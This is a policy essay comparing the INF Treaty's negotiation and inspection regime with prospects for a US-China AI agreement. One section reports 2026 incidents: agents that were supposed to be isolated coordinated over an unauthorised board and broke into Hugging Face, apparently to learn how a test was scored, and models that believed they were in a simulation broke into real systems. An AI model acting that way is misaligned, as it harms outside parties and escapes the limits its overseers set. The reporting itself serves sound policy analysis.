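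Yakovlev recommended a concession because the American president was weak, which counts against the view that Moscow yielded to American strength. It does not refute the case for deployment, however, because Yakovlev was explaining why the missiles should be settled separately and soon. Gorbachev did not need to be told why he should want the Pershing IIs gone. The larger treaty that Gorbachev hoped to get in return did not come until 1991, after Reagan had left office.

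### Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons

Fischer and Granieri both argue that Reagan's arms build-up and his disarmament proposals were parts of one policy. He wanted to build up arms until the Soviets agreed to reductions, and then to reduce as far as possible, preferably to zero. Fischer counts about 150 times that he called for eliminating nuclear weapons before he left office. She thinks he was wrong to believe the Soviets had to be compelled, because their leaders already wanted to end the arms race.

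Reagan welcomed Soviet proposals for abolishing nuclear weapons that his officials distrusted, which suggests his own support for abolition was sincere. When Gorbachev's plan arrived in January 1986, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Some advisers wanted to dismiss it as a publicity stunt, but he refused. Shultz told the State Department's arms control officials that he knew many of them opposed abolition, but that the president thought it "a hell of a good idea". Because the allies objected and Shultz's department fought with Weinberger's, Reagan ultimately replied only on the intermediate-range missiles.

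Reagan's conviction mattered again in 1987, when several of his oldest supporters turned against him. The conservative magazine *National Review* put "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover. If he had proposed eliminating the missiles only to embarrass Moscow, this opposition would have given him good excuses to back out.

But Reagan held the same views in 1981, when the talks failed, so they cannot explain the change. Fischer once argued that Reagan reversed course in late 1983 and early 1984, which would better explain the timing, but she has since largely withdrawn that argument. His attachment to SDI also delayed the treaty. Fischer blames Reagan for refusing to confine SDI to laboratories, where it would probably have stayed for two decades anyway, and Gorbachev for making everything else depend on it.

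Reagan's political position did change on the American side. Granieri describes him as badly damaged by Iran-Contra and in need of a success in 1987. Yakovlev had noticed this too from Moscow.

### What the protests did

Historians disagree widely about how much the peace movement mattered. According to the literature surveys in Gassert and colleagues, Lawrence Wittner credits it with influencing both the Kremlin and Western governments, while Claudia Kemper finds that the American movement had a negligible effect on deployment decisions. The timing supports the sceptics, since the demonstrations were largest in the early 1980s, when there was no agreement, and the movement had shrunk by the time the treaty was signed.

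The clearest effect of European opposition to the missiles was on what the Americans proposed. Weinberger had recommended the zero option as a way "to capture world opinion", and in early 1983 a Pentagon paper defended keeping it on the same grounds. The paper argued that European opponents of the missiles now had a stake in the talks, but "abandon 'zero' and their interest will diminish sharply". Shultz later told The World that the United States had been negotiating with the European public as well as with the Soviets.

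The protests also weakened NATO's bargaining position. Bohlen and colleagues write that Moscow refused every compromise before November 1983 because it saw a good chance that opposition in the host countries would stop the deployment. If so, the protests helped to cause the deadlock, by giving Soviet leaders a reason to wait for something they might get without making concessions. This does not fit Bohlen and colleagues' claim that the protests had little effect on the course of the negotiation.

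The peace movement made the zero option politically useful, but it also made the Soviets less willing to accept it while the protests might still stop the deployment. After the deployment went ahead, only the first effect remained. Western leaders had told their voters for years that they wanted zero, so they could not easily refuse when Gorbachev offered it. Kohl is the best example. Gassert and colleagues argue that he accepted the second zero, and later gave up the Pershing IAs, partly because West German opinion had moved towards the peace movement's position and he could not face another autumn of protests like that of 1983.

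European opinion mattered in Moscow too, as Yakovlev's second argument shows. So did a conversation in March 1987, when Margaret Thatcher told Gorbachev that Soviet forces in Europe, and memories of the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, frightened people in the West. He repeated this to the Politburo several times.

### What each explanation means for AI

If NATO had to deploy its missiles to get Soviet agreement, the United States needs something that China badly wants removed and that it is willing to remove. The dual-track decision offered to negotiate over NATO's missiles from the start, whereas McGuire would leave the bargain until later. Goldstein and Salib's proposal to use the threat of pressure to obtain a deal is closer to what NATO did. Under either approach, the United States would have to decide what to give up. It could destroy every Pershing II and be no worse off than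 in 1979, but it has no obvious way to give up a lead in AI.

If Gorbachev was the decisive factor, pressure cannot produce an agreement on any timetable, because the United States did not choose him. US officials could only notice the change and respond, and some were slow to do so. On 24 November 1987, two weeks before the treaty was signed, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that "protect existing Soviet advantages". McGuire's reading of Chinese motives could likewise be correct today and out of date within a few years. The conversations with American visitors in February 1987 led directly to Yakovlev's memorandum, which is a reason to keep unofficial contacts open in the meantime.

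If Reagan's convictions mattered, an AI agreement would need an American president who wants the limits for their own sake and will defend them against his or her own party. Proposing a mutual ban on superintelligence just because Beijing is expected to refuse would also be risky, since Beijing might eventually accept. Weinberger's Defense Department proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981 expecting the Soviet Union to refuse, and the Soviet Union agreed six years later.

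The peace movement put pressure on elected governments in the West and very little on Moscow, and protest over AI would probably put far more pressure on Washington than on Beijing. This should worry those who want a pause, because public alarm about AI could make a treaty popular in the United States but also persuade Chinese leaders to wait, if they thought Americans might stop on their own. Sanders's call for a treaty that binds both countries avoids this problem, but the bill he announced with Casar would pause American development before China had agreed to anything.

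### Pressure and the war scare of 1983

Pressure can also frighten a rival into doing something worse than refusing to negotiate. The usual example is Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It took place in early November 1983, about two weeks before the first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany. In the account that Granieri calls long dominant, nervous Soviet leaders took the exercise for preparation for a real attack, and their reaction, together with the approaching US election, led Reagan to soften his tone towards Moscow.

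Historians dispute both parts of this story. Nate Jones subtitled his book on Able Archer "The Secret History of the NATO Exercise That Almost Triggered Nuclear War". Simon Miles, another historian, has argued that there was no near miss. Granieri accepts that Reagan's policy appeared to change around then, but thinks his aims had been the same all along. If the scare was real, it is poor support for a strategy of pressure, even though a treaty followed, because a fatal mistake could have come first.

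Other evidence besides Able Archer supports the case for caution. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired", because the Soviet government settled in for a long confrontation instead of making new proposals. Signals meant to deter Soviet leaders could also confuse them. In 1980 newspapers reported that President Carter had approved plans for limited nuclear strikes. Andrew Marshall, a senior Pentagon official, thought the plans would make the danger of war clearer to Soviet leaders. Adrian Danilevich, a Soviet war planner, later told American interviewers that "you confused us terribly", because a war limited to Europe would have spared the United States and devastated his own country.

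McGuire expects a longer American lead to bring China into negotiations, but NATO's missiles at first led the Soviets to leave the talks. A Chinese government that believed it was about to lose permanently could start a crash programme with fewer safety checks, steal American models, or attack the data centres that train them.

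## Whether the United States and China would gain from restraint

An agreement between two governments will hold only if each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. The INF Treaty met this condition fairly easily because the missiles it banned were a small part of each superpower's arsenal. An AI agreement is likely to find it harder to meet, since neither the United States nor China has an obvious substitute for the most capable models.

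### What each side could fall back on

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* estimates that the United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 40,000 before they began reducing their stockpiles. The United States and Russia each still have roughly 4,000 strategic warheads.

The banned missiles were few next to totals like these, and Bohlen and colleagues call the remaining forces "strategic insurance". Those forces protected a government that kept the treaty while its rival cheated. A few dozen hidden SS-20s could not have stopped American submarines from retaliating, which also made cheating less tempting. The missiles earned no money, so eliminating them hurt no country's economy.

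Nuclear weapons might likewise protect the loser of an AI race, if Fearon is right that they would still deter the winner. But a nuclear threat would not be credible over a lost export market or a stolen database, and it would not protect a country if AI enabled its rival to find and disable its missiles.

Existing AI models are another possible form of insurance against a cheating rival. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running them, which would preserve much of AI's present commercial value. But old models are worse insurance than old missiles. A 1970s missile could still destroy a city in 1987 whatever the other side had built since, while last year's model may be of little use against a far better one.

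If both countries kept their chips and engineers, either could also rely on being able to resume training if the other violated the agreement. But the same chips and engineers would make it quicker for a country to break out of the agreement.

The last candidate is sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, and would launch cyberattacks on its data centres, or even bomb them, to stop it. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government confident that it could stop a secret project this way would have less to fear from signing an agreement. But it would have to find the project first, and attacking another nuclear power's territory could start the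 war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

In 1987, long-range nuclear forces still deterred attack when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles. Nuclear weapons come closest to playing that role in an AI agreement, provided that an AI lead never becomes decisive, and neither government can be sure of that. McGuire wrote in the spring that AI was rapidly becoming the largest driver of the global economy, so even a lead that could not decide a war would be expensive to give up.

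Some commercial pressures favour restraint, however. Mahmood reports that a leaked filing showed Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and that Chinese AI shares had fallen 40 per cent since June. He suspects that some laboratories would welcome an excuse to spend less.

### A simple condition for compliance

A small model shows how the value of cheating affects the amount of detection an agreement needs. Suppose both countries have signed. A country that complies gets R, the value to it of mutual restraint. A country that cheats gets B if its rival fails to notice in time, and nothing if the rival does notice. Call the chance of timely detection p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)B on average, and a country does at least as well by complying when

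R ≥ (1 − p)B, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − R/B.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate anything about AI or missiles.

| Value of restraint (R) | Value of undetected cheating (B) | Chance of timely detection needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 |

When the value of restraint (R) is 10, a prize for cheating (B) of 20 requires a 50% chance of catching a cheat, while a prize of 100 requires a 90% chance. Strategic insurance kept B low in 1987, so the superpowers could tolerate some doubt about each other's compliance. If a secret AI project could win a lasting advantage, B would be very large, and inspectors would have to be nearly certain of finding the project. The table's last row shows that raising the value of restraint helps as much as improving inspection.

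Detection also has to be timely, which is difficult when the technology advances quickly. McGuire estimated in the spring that the hacking abilities of AI models were doubling every four months. At that pace, a project that stayed hidden for eight months would quadruple its models' hacking abilities.

Harsher punishment can partly make up for weaker detection. If a country that is caught loses 100 instead of getting nothing, perhaps because other countries cut off its chip supply, the B = 100 case needs a detection chance of only 0.45.

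The most important omission is that winning the race might itself be a disaster. Suppose the cheater has a chance q of losing control of what it has secretly built, and would then lose 300 instead of gaining B. With B at 100, the average prize from undetected cheating falls to 100 − 400q. If q is 20 per cent, the prize is only 20, and an even chance of detection is again enough to deter cheating. Above 22.5 per cent, a rational government would not cheat even if it were certain to escape detection. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction from superintelligence, so they would regard the prize as mostly imaginary. A government that thinks the danger is small would still see a prize of nearly 100. The two governments could therefore agree on every detail of inspection and still disagree about whether either would be tempted to cheat.

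The model also leaves out the payoff to a country that complies while its rival cheats. That payoff could be far below zero, and the country might therefore refuse to sign even if it had no wish to cheat. The model also doesn't compare restraint with having no agreement. Both countries would have to prefer restraint to an open race, and the one that expects to win the race needs a larger R than the one that expects to lose.

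Inspection can also expose secrets, a trade-off that *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes, so more inspection would raise p but lower R. Finally, the model treats each country as a single decision-maker that knows p. Real governments would have to guess p, might act on false alarms, and would have to control companies with their own interests.

Mahmood describes today's situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody wants to slow down alone. The two countries have no agreed inspections, so p in the model depends on what spies and satellites happen to find. Both governments appear to think that B is larger than R.

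### Do rivals agree only at parity?

In his September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues treaty by treaty that rivals limit strategic weapons only at parity, or after one of them has given up hope of winning. Most of his examples fit this claim. SALT II in 1979, START in 1991 and New START in 2010 all set identical ceilings for both sides.

The INF Treaty fits McGuire's rule less neatly. He treats it as a loser's bargain, and the Soviet Union did destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But the cuts were unequal because the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy, and both countries ended with none of the kinds the treaty banned. The two superpowers were also near parity in long-range weapons, so the treaty could just as well illustrate the first half of his rule. The rule is hard to disprove if it can explain the same treaty in two opposite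 ways.

The Soviet Union was ahead in the class of missiles the treaty banned, and it gave up more of them than the United States did. McGuire would answer, fairly, that Moscow was losing the wider competition. But the comparison is awkward for his argument when applied to AI, because the United States would have more to scrap.

SALT I, the 1972 agreement on long-range missiles, shows how rivals can reach parity when they have different advantages. It froze the number of missiles on each side, which left the Soviet Union with more, but it did not limit the number of warheads per missile, where the United States was well ahead. McGuire reasonably counts this as parity, although the two sides were equal on neither measure. An AI agreement might balance an American lead in models against something China has more of, although nobody has yet proposed a convincing exchange.

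The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year is more encouraging. The United States had better missile-defence technology and accepted equal limits anyway. McGuire explains that American officials did not expect to gain from their lead, since the Soviet Union could overwhelm any defence by building more missiles, which were comparatively cheap. A leading state may therefore accept limits when it does not expect to gain from its lead. In AI, the United States might come to see its lead this way if Chinese developers could always copy its advances within months.

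The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is the hardest case for the rule to explain. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union at the time, and Moscow had not given up, since it spent the next decade catching up. McGuire says the treaty fits because its limits were identical and both countries had already tested extensively. But in his article before the May summit, he credited the 1963 agreements to the fear left by the Cuban Missile Crisis, a third route to agreement that requires neither parity nor defeat.

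The treaty allowed both sides to keep testing underground, so it limited their competition only slightly. The record therefore supports a weaker rule than McGuire's. Unequal rivals can agree on limits that don't restrict their main competition, especially after a scare, but there is no clear example of a country accepting limits on the main competition while it still hoped to win. Most of the record also comes from a single pair of rivals, and a handful of treaties cannot show what China would do.

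### The American lead and the chip rule

By McGuire's standard, conditions in 2026 are poor, because the United States leads by six to twelve months, which is more than parity but still leaves China hope of catching up. The gap in hardware is much wider, whether China makes 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States, as McGuire says, or 4 per cent, as Mahmood reports.

Both countries believe they can win. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Lonergan), and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed the September talks to Washington's fear that Beijing was gaining an advantage.

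American chip policy has meanwhile changed direction, with the Trump administration agreeing in December 2025 to let China buy more capable AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump seemed to have received nothing in return, and that he had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering any chips. The concession turned out to be worth less to China than expected. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He also said that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

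Rented computing matters more. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to American chips abroad.

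Moonshot's estimate supports McGuire's view that tighter controls could widen the American lead. It is much less certain that tighter controls would bring Beijing to negotiate. Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Beijing was pursuing its own chip industry long before the United States restricted sales.

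The chip controls are also not much of a bargaining tool unless Washington is willing to trade them. Goldstein and Salib's plan to use throttling as a threat depends on that willingness, but Bessent said the United States would keep the controls in place.

A wider American lead would also affect the two countries' incentives differently. With fewer chips, China would gain less from a secret project. But an American government two years ahead would have more to gain from breaking the agreement, so China would need stronger proof of American compliance. McGuire addresses Chinese cheating but says little about why Beijing should trust a dominant United States.

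### The break-ins of 2026

A shared fear may have helped produce the agreements of 1963, and the AI incidents of 2026 are the closest thing so far to a new one. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

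Anthropic disclosed four more cases between July and September. It had told its Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

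These incidents make the danger of losing control more concrete. The companies had not told their agents to attack outsiders, and an agent with internet access can reach systems in any country. The incidents are a reason to raise q, the chance in the model above that a country's own secret project goes wrong.

The break-ins are weaker evidence that China and the United States see the same danger. The models involved were American, so Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American companies should slow down first. Bessent drew nearly the opposite lesson in November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The break-ins also did not frighten governments as the Cuban crisis had. Washington and Beijing have agreed on something like the 1963 hotline but nothing like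 the test ban, and their leaders had decided to hold AI talks in May, before the break-ins.

### What China has said it wants

For years, the Chinese government has asked for talks on AI. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, it warned that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Chinese leaders also worry about their hold on power. According to Mahmood, China's spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule.

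That worry could make Beijing more willing to accept limits on the most powerful models. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that nobody knows how well such models would conform to China's strict ideological demands. If Beijing doubted that it could control them, the article suggests, it might concentrate on putting good-enough AI into factories and military equipment instead. China would then lose less from a ban on frontier training. But the article also predicts that Beijing would try to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantages, so the rivalry would continue.

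The form of an agreement is another difficulty. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) finds that the two governments disagree about the role of the United Nations and the values AI rules should reflect. China has been building its own coalition and by July 2026 had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

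Presenting the INF Treaty as a model may make China less willing to agree to restraint, because the Soviet Union dissolved four years after signing it. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in which the columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but it is consistent with McGuire's report that Chinese military strategists think arms control weakened Moscow.

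### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) traces the AI talks to their May summit in Beijing. The first session took place in the United States shortly before Xi's visit in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the session was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. A trade forum can arrange an exchange of views, but it has no inspectors and little technical knowledge of AI.

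After the Washington summit, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further round of talks. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called this a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and that both leaders agreed to the term. The Chinese statement added that "AI must be kept under human control".

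The incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network. It would not stop either country from building such an agent, and it depends on the country at fault to report itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

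Within a week, Trump had moved away from cooperation. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down such calls and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. Mahmood says the accord provides for outside audits that monitor models during training and use. These audits are closer to verification than anything Trump has agreed with Xi, but the accord has no legal force and applies only to American companies that volunteer.

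At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent, giving details the next day, first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions". Neither government has said what counts as a major action or as human involvement. As worded, the November statement goes further than the 2024 accord on nuclear weapons, which McGuire had expected to remain the only one of its kind. But neither government gives up much while the terms are so vague, and the statement includes no way to check what the software in a missile or drone is doing.

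By early December there was no public confirmation that the AI dialogue planned for November had taken place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent on 11 November as saying that the two countries had launched a dialogue, but on 17 November EconoTimes described the talks as still to come.

None of these steps limits what either country may build or allows inspection, so a country would gain little by breaking them, and the compliance condition hardly matters. The next candidates are similar. *Before parity* proposes extending the principle of human control to biological threats that AI makes worse, and McGuire agrees that neither country wants terrorists to have a model that can design a weapon. A limit on frontier training would be the first agreement under which a country could gain much by cheating.

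Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls were still in dispute after their Shenzhen meeting and that the trade truce expires on 10 January. Tariffs and the truce are expected to be the main topics in Miami.

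## How the treaty's inspections worked

American negotiators had sought inspections on Soviet soil for more than thirty years before the INF Treaty provided them. The nearest precedent was the Stockholm agreement of 1986, which let 35 states send four-person teams to watch one another's largest military exercises. The United States used that right once in 1987. Under the INF Treaty, the superpowers could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first full year.

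These figures come from Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American agency that carried out the inspections. Harahan was the agency's historian, so he is very good on procedures and numbers but perhaps a little generous about results.

### "Any time and place"

The United States set out its inspection demands in the draft treaty of 4 March 1987. The National Security Archive says Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting this "any time and place" proposal. When Shultz raised verification in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered stricter terms than Washington was ready for. According to The Aerospace Corporation (2021), Soviet negotiators had agreed in principle by July to exchange data, let observers watch the destruction of missiles and allow on-site inspection. The Soviet resistance that Bohlen and colleagues remember may have been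 largely about details.

Moscow's acceptance created a problem for Washington, because Soviet inspectors would receive the same rights as American inspectors. If Americans could go anywhere in the Soviet Union, Soviet officers could ask to see American weapons laboratories, intelligence sites and private factories that had nothing to do with the banned missiles. Washington dropped its demand for such access that summer, and the final treaty allowed inspectors to visit only sites that the two governments had listed. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the US inspection agency, said in 1988 that it was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

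There was a reasonable argument for narrower inspections. Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, points out that a total worldwide ban was easier to verify, and Gorbachev had accepted one in July. But even a total ban requires some way to detect forbidden missiles, and Washington had just given up one way of doing so.

The wish to keep Soviet inspectors out of American sites probably mattered at least as much. Even under the narrower rules, the US service chiefs worried about Soviet officers on their bases. Harahan gives this as one reason planners put the new inspection agency in the Defense Department. The director of the FBI chose the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence.

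Officials acknowledged that the matter was still open. Frank Carlucci, who had replaced Weinberger as defence secretary, told senators in 1988 that START, the planned treaty on long-range weapons, would probably need some right to inspect sites on demand.

### Declaring the SS-20s

The SS-20 is the best missile to follow through the system, since it started the dispute and gave the inspectors their hardest problem.

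The process began with a memorandum attached to the treaty, in which both governments listed every missile, launcher and piece of support equipment they had on 1 November 1987. They also gave each site's coordinates in degrees, minutes and seconds, and supplied site diagrams, photographs of each type of missile, and dimensions and weights. Both updated the lists when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and every six months afterwards. The Soviet Union declared 654 SS-20s and named 130 sites for all its missiles, while the United States named 31 sites.

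These lists also made satellites more useful. Under Article VIII, an SS-20 was allowed only in a declared deployment area, at a declared support site or in transit, and a transit could last no more than 25 days. A photograph of an SS-20 parked anywhere else would have been evidence of a violation, even to someone who did not know how many the Soviet Union owned.

Inspectors also had to be able to recognise an SS-20, or a container that might hold one. An American naval officer, Commander John Williams, took a team to six Soviet sites, where they randomly picked one missile, one launcher and one item of support equipment of each type and measured them. American inspectors used the team's measurements from then on. A Soviet team did the same with the American missiles.

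The treaty provided five kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | When | Largest team | Notice | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | 10 | 16 hours before landing; site named at least four hours after landing | 114 American, 31 Soviet |
| Elimination | July 1988 to May 1991 | 20 | 72 hours before landing | 129 American, 64 Soviet |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's closure | 10 | As for baseline | By August 1988, 16 American and 5 Soviet, doubling as baseline visits |
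| Short-notice | For 13 years | 10 | As for baseline | Up to 20 a year for each side at first |
| Portal monitoring | For up to 13 years | 30 | None: inspectors lived beside the plant | One plant in each country |

By May 1991 American inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections, and Soviet inspectors more than 230.

### Checking the declaration

The first American team landed in Moscow on the morning of 1 July 1988, led by Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the Marine Corps. Soviet officials knew who was coming but not where the team wanted to go. After the minimum wait of four hours, Kelley named Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in Byelorussia. The Soviets then had nine hours to get him there. Within an hour of hearing the base's name, they also had to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving it, so the base commander had little time to hide anything.

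At Rechitsa the commander briefed the team for about an hour, using a diagram showing where every declared item was. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m. local time. Kelley could have stayed for 24 hours but said he was finished after about eight. He and the Soviet escort leader then signed two copies of a report in English and Russian.

Under the treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a team like Kelley's could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold the smallest banned item, post people at the exits and search vehicles on their way out. Inspectors could measure a missile but not open it. They carried tape measures, scales, radiation detectors and instant cameras. Only the hosts could use the cameras, at the inspectors' request, and each side kept a print. If the hosts could not explain something, the inspectors recorded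 the question in the report.

Inspectors reported only what they had counted, and officials in Washington and Moscow decided whether the other side was complying.

American teams inspected 129 of the 130 Soviet sites over 60 days. The exception was the missile plant at Votkinsk, where other inspectors were beginning a long-term stay. The two sides together recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than they had declared.

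Inspectors found some discrepancies. At an air base in Arizona, several American cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs, and the Soviet inspectors wanted to know whether the United States had more models of the missile than it had declared. The senior American escort, Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, recalled that they accused nobody and asked questions he thought were very logical.

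### Destroying them

The Soviet Union had to give 30 days' notice before it began to destroy a group of SS-20s, and name the base they were coming from. It withdrew them in whole regiments. The missiles and their launchers travelled separately, so that no crew could fire one on the way. At the elimination site, American inspectors checked the number and type against the Soviet notice before the destruction began.

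In the treaty's first six months, the Soviet Union eliminated 72 SS-20 missiles by launching them from bases in Siberia. The treaty allowed up to 100 such launches. American inspectors checked each missile's type, then watched the launch from a safe distance. Most of the other SS-20s went to Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, where crews blew them up and crushed the front sections. At Sarny in Ukraine, workers cut up the vehicles used to launch the missiles.

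The negotiators had also worried that a side might gain a temporary advantage before the final deadline if it destroyed its best missiles last. The treaty therefore limited each side, by the 29th month, to deployed launchers for no more than 171 warheads. Each SS-20 missile carried three warheads, so this allowed at most 57 SS-20 launchers.

| End of treaty year | SS-20s destroyed so far |
|---|---|
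| First (May 1989) | 192 |
| Second (May 1990) | 454 |
| Third (May 1991) | 654 |

Soviet crews blew up the last two SS-20s on 12 May 1991 and destroyed the last launchers on 28 May, a few days before the deadline.

### Empty bases and surprise visits

Once the missiles had left a base, the owner had to demolish the structures that supported them, stop all related activity and notify the other side. Inspectors then had 60 days to check the base in person. The owner could use the base for something else afterwards.

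Missiles could be moved back to an empty base, so the treaty added short-notice inspections. Each side could inspect any of the other's listed bases or support sites, active or closed, except missile factories and elimination sites. The number of these inspections allowed each year fell over time.

| Years after the treaty took effect | Inspections a year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20 | 60 |
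| 4 to 8 | 15 | 75 |
| 9 to 13 | 10 | 50 |
| All 13 | | 185 |

Article XI, as it appears in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), set these yearly inspection quotas for each party. Each party could make no more than half of its yearly visits in any one allied country.

With twenty visits a year to 130 Soviet sites, American inspectors would reach an average site about once every six or seven years. This was too infrequent to keep watch on every base, but the inspectors chose the site after they had landed, so the Soviet Union could not safely put missiles back at any of them.

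### A missile that looked like an SS-20

Counting declared missiles would not have stopped the Soviet Union from secretly building banned SS-20s and passing them off as SS-25s, a new intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. Workers assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, in the plant that had assembled the SS-20. The first stage, the section whose motor burns first, looked similar on both missiles. Each missile left the plant sealed in a canister on a special railway car, and the canisters and cars were also much alike.

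Soviet negotiators disclosed late in the talks that one stage of the SS-25 resembled a stage of the SS-20. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union to go on making one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of the SS-20, provided that no other stage was similar too. Inspectors therefore had to check the length of the second stage inside a closed tube. It was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25.

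Without effective inspections, the Soviet Union could have kept building SS-20s and sent them to SS-25 bases, where they would have looked like legal missiles from the outside. The treaty addressed this partly by letting American inspectors visit former SS-20 bases at short notice if SS-25 units had moved in. The inspectors could not open an SS-25 canister, but they could measure it and hold a radiation detector against it. The detector helped distinguish the missiles because an SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one.

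At other SS-25 bases the United States relied on satellites. Up to six times a year it could name one base and ask to see its missiles. Within six hours the Soviet crews had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters, drive the launchers into the open, and leave them there until 12 hours after the request. This right lasted until START came into force or for three years, whichever was shorter. The treaty gave it to both parties, but only the Soviet Union had missiles of this kind.

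### The inspectors at Votkinsk

The treaty provided portal monitoring at the Votkinsk plant. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant, watch its gates day and night and patrol its 4.7-kilometre fence, but they could not go inside. The Soviet Union had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to be an SS-20, and the inspectors could stop and measure any vehicle that left. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

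Colonel Douglas Englund brought the first team on 2 July 1988. They lived in a hotel in the city, which had been closed to foreigners, until Soviet builders finished a compound outside the gates the following spring. Most of the later inspectors were employees of an American contractor, Hughes Technical Services. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, worked 12-hour shifts watching the traffic. She called the experience "the adventure of all adventures" and described 30 people confined to about two and a half acres, who had to ask a day ahead to go out and always went with an escort.

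Opening eight canisters a year was a deterrent, but it left a good chance of missing a disguised missile. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the plant shipped 40 missiles in a year and four were disguised SS-20s. If the inspectors opened eight canisters at random, they would miss all four about 39 per cent of the time. If only one were disguised, they would miss it 80 per cent of the time.

The Americans therefore wanted to look inside every canister. The treaty allowed them to install equipment that imaged the contents without damaging them, and they chose an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable would pull the railway car through a special building while the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The United States did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until this machine was working.

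### The CargoScan dispute

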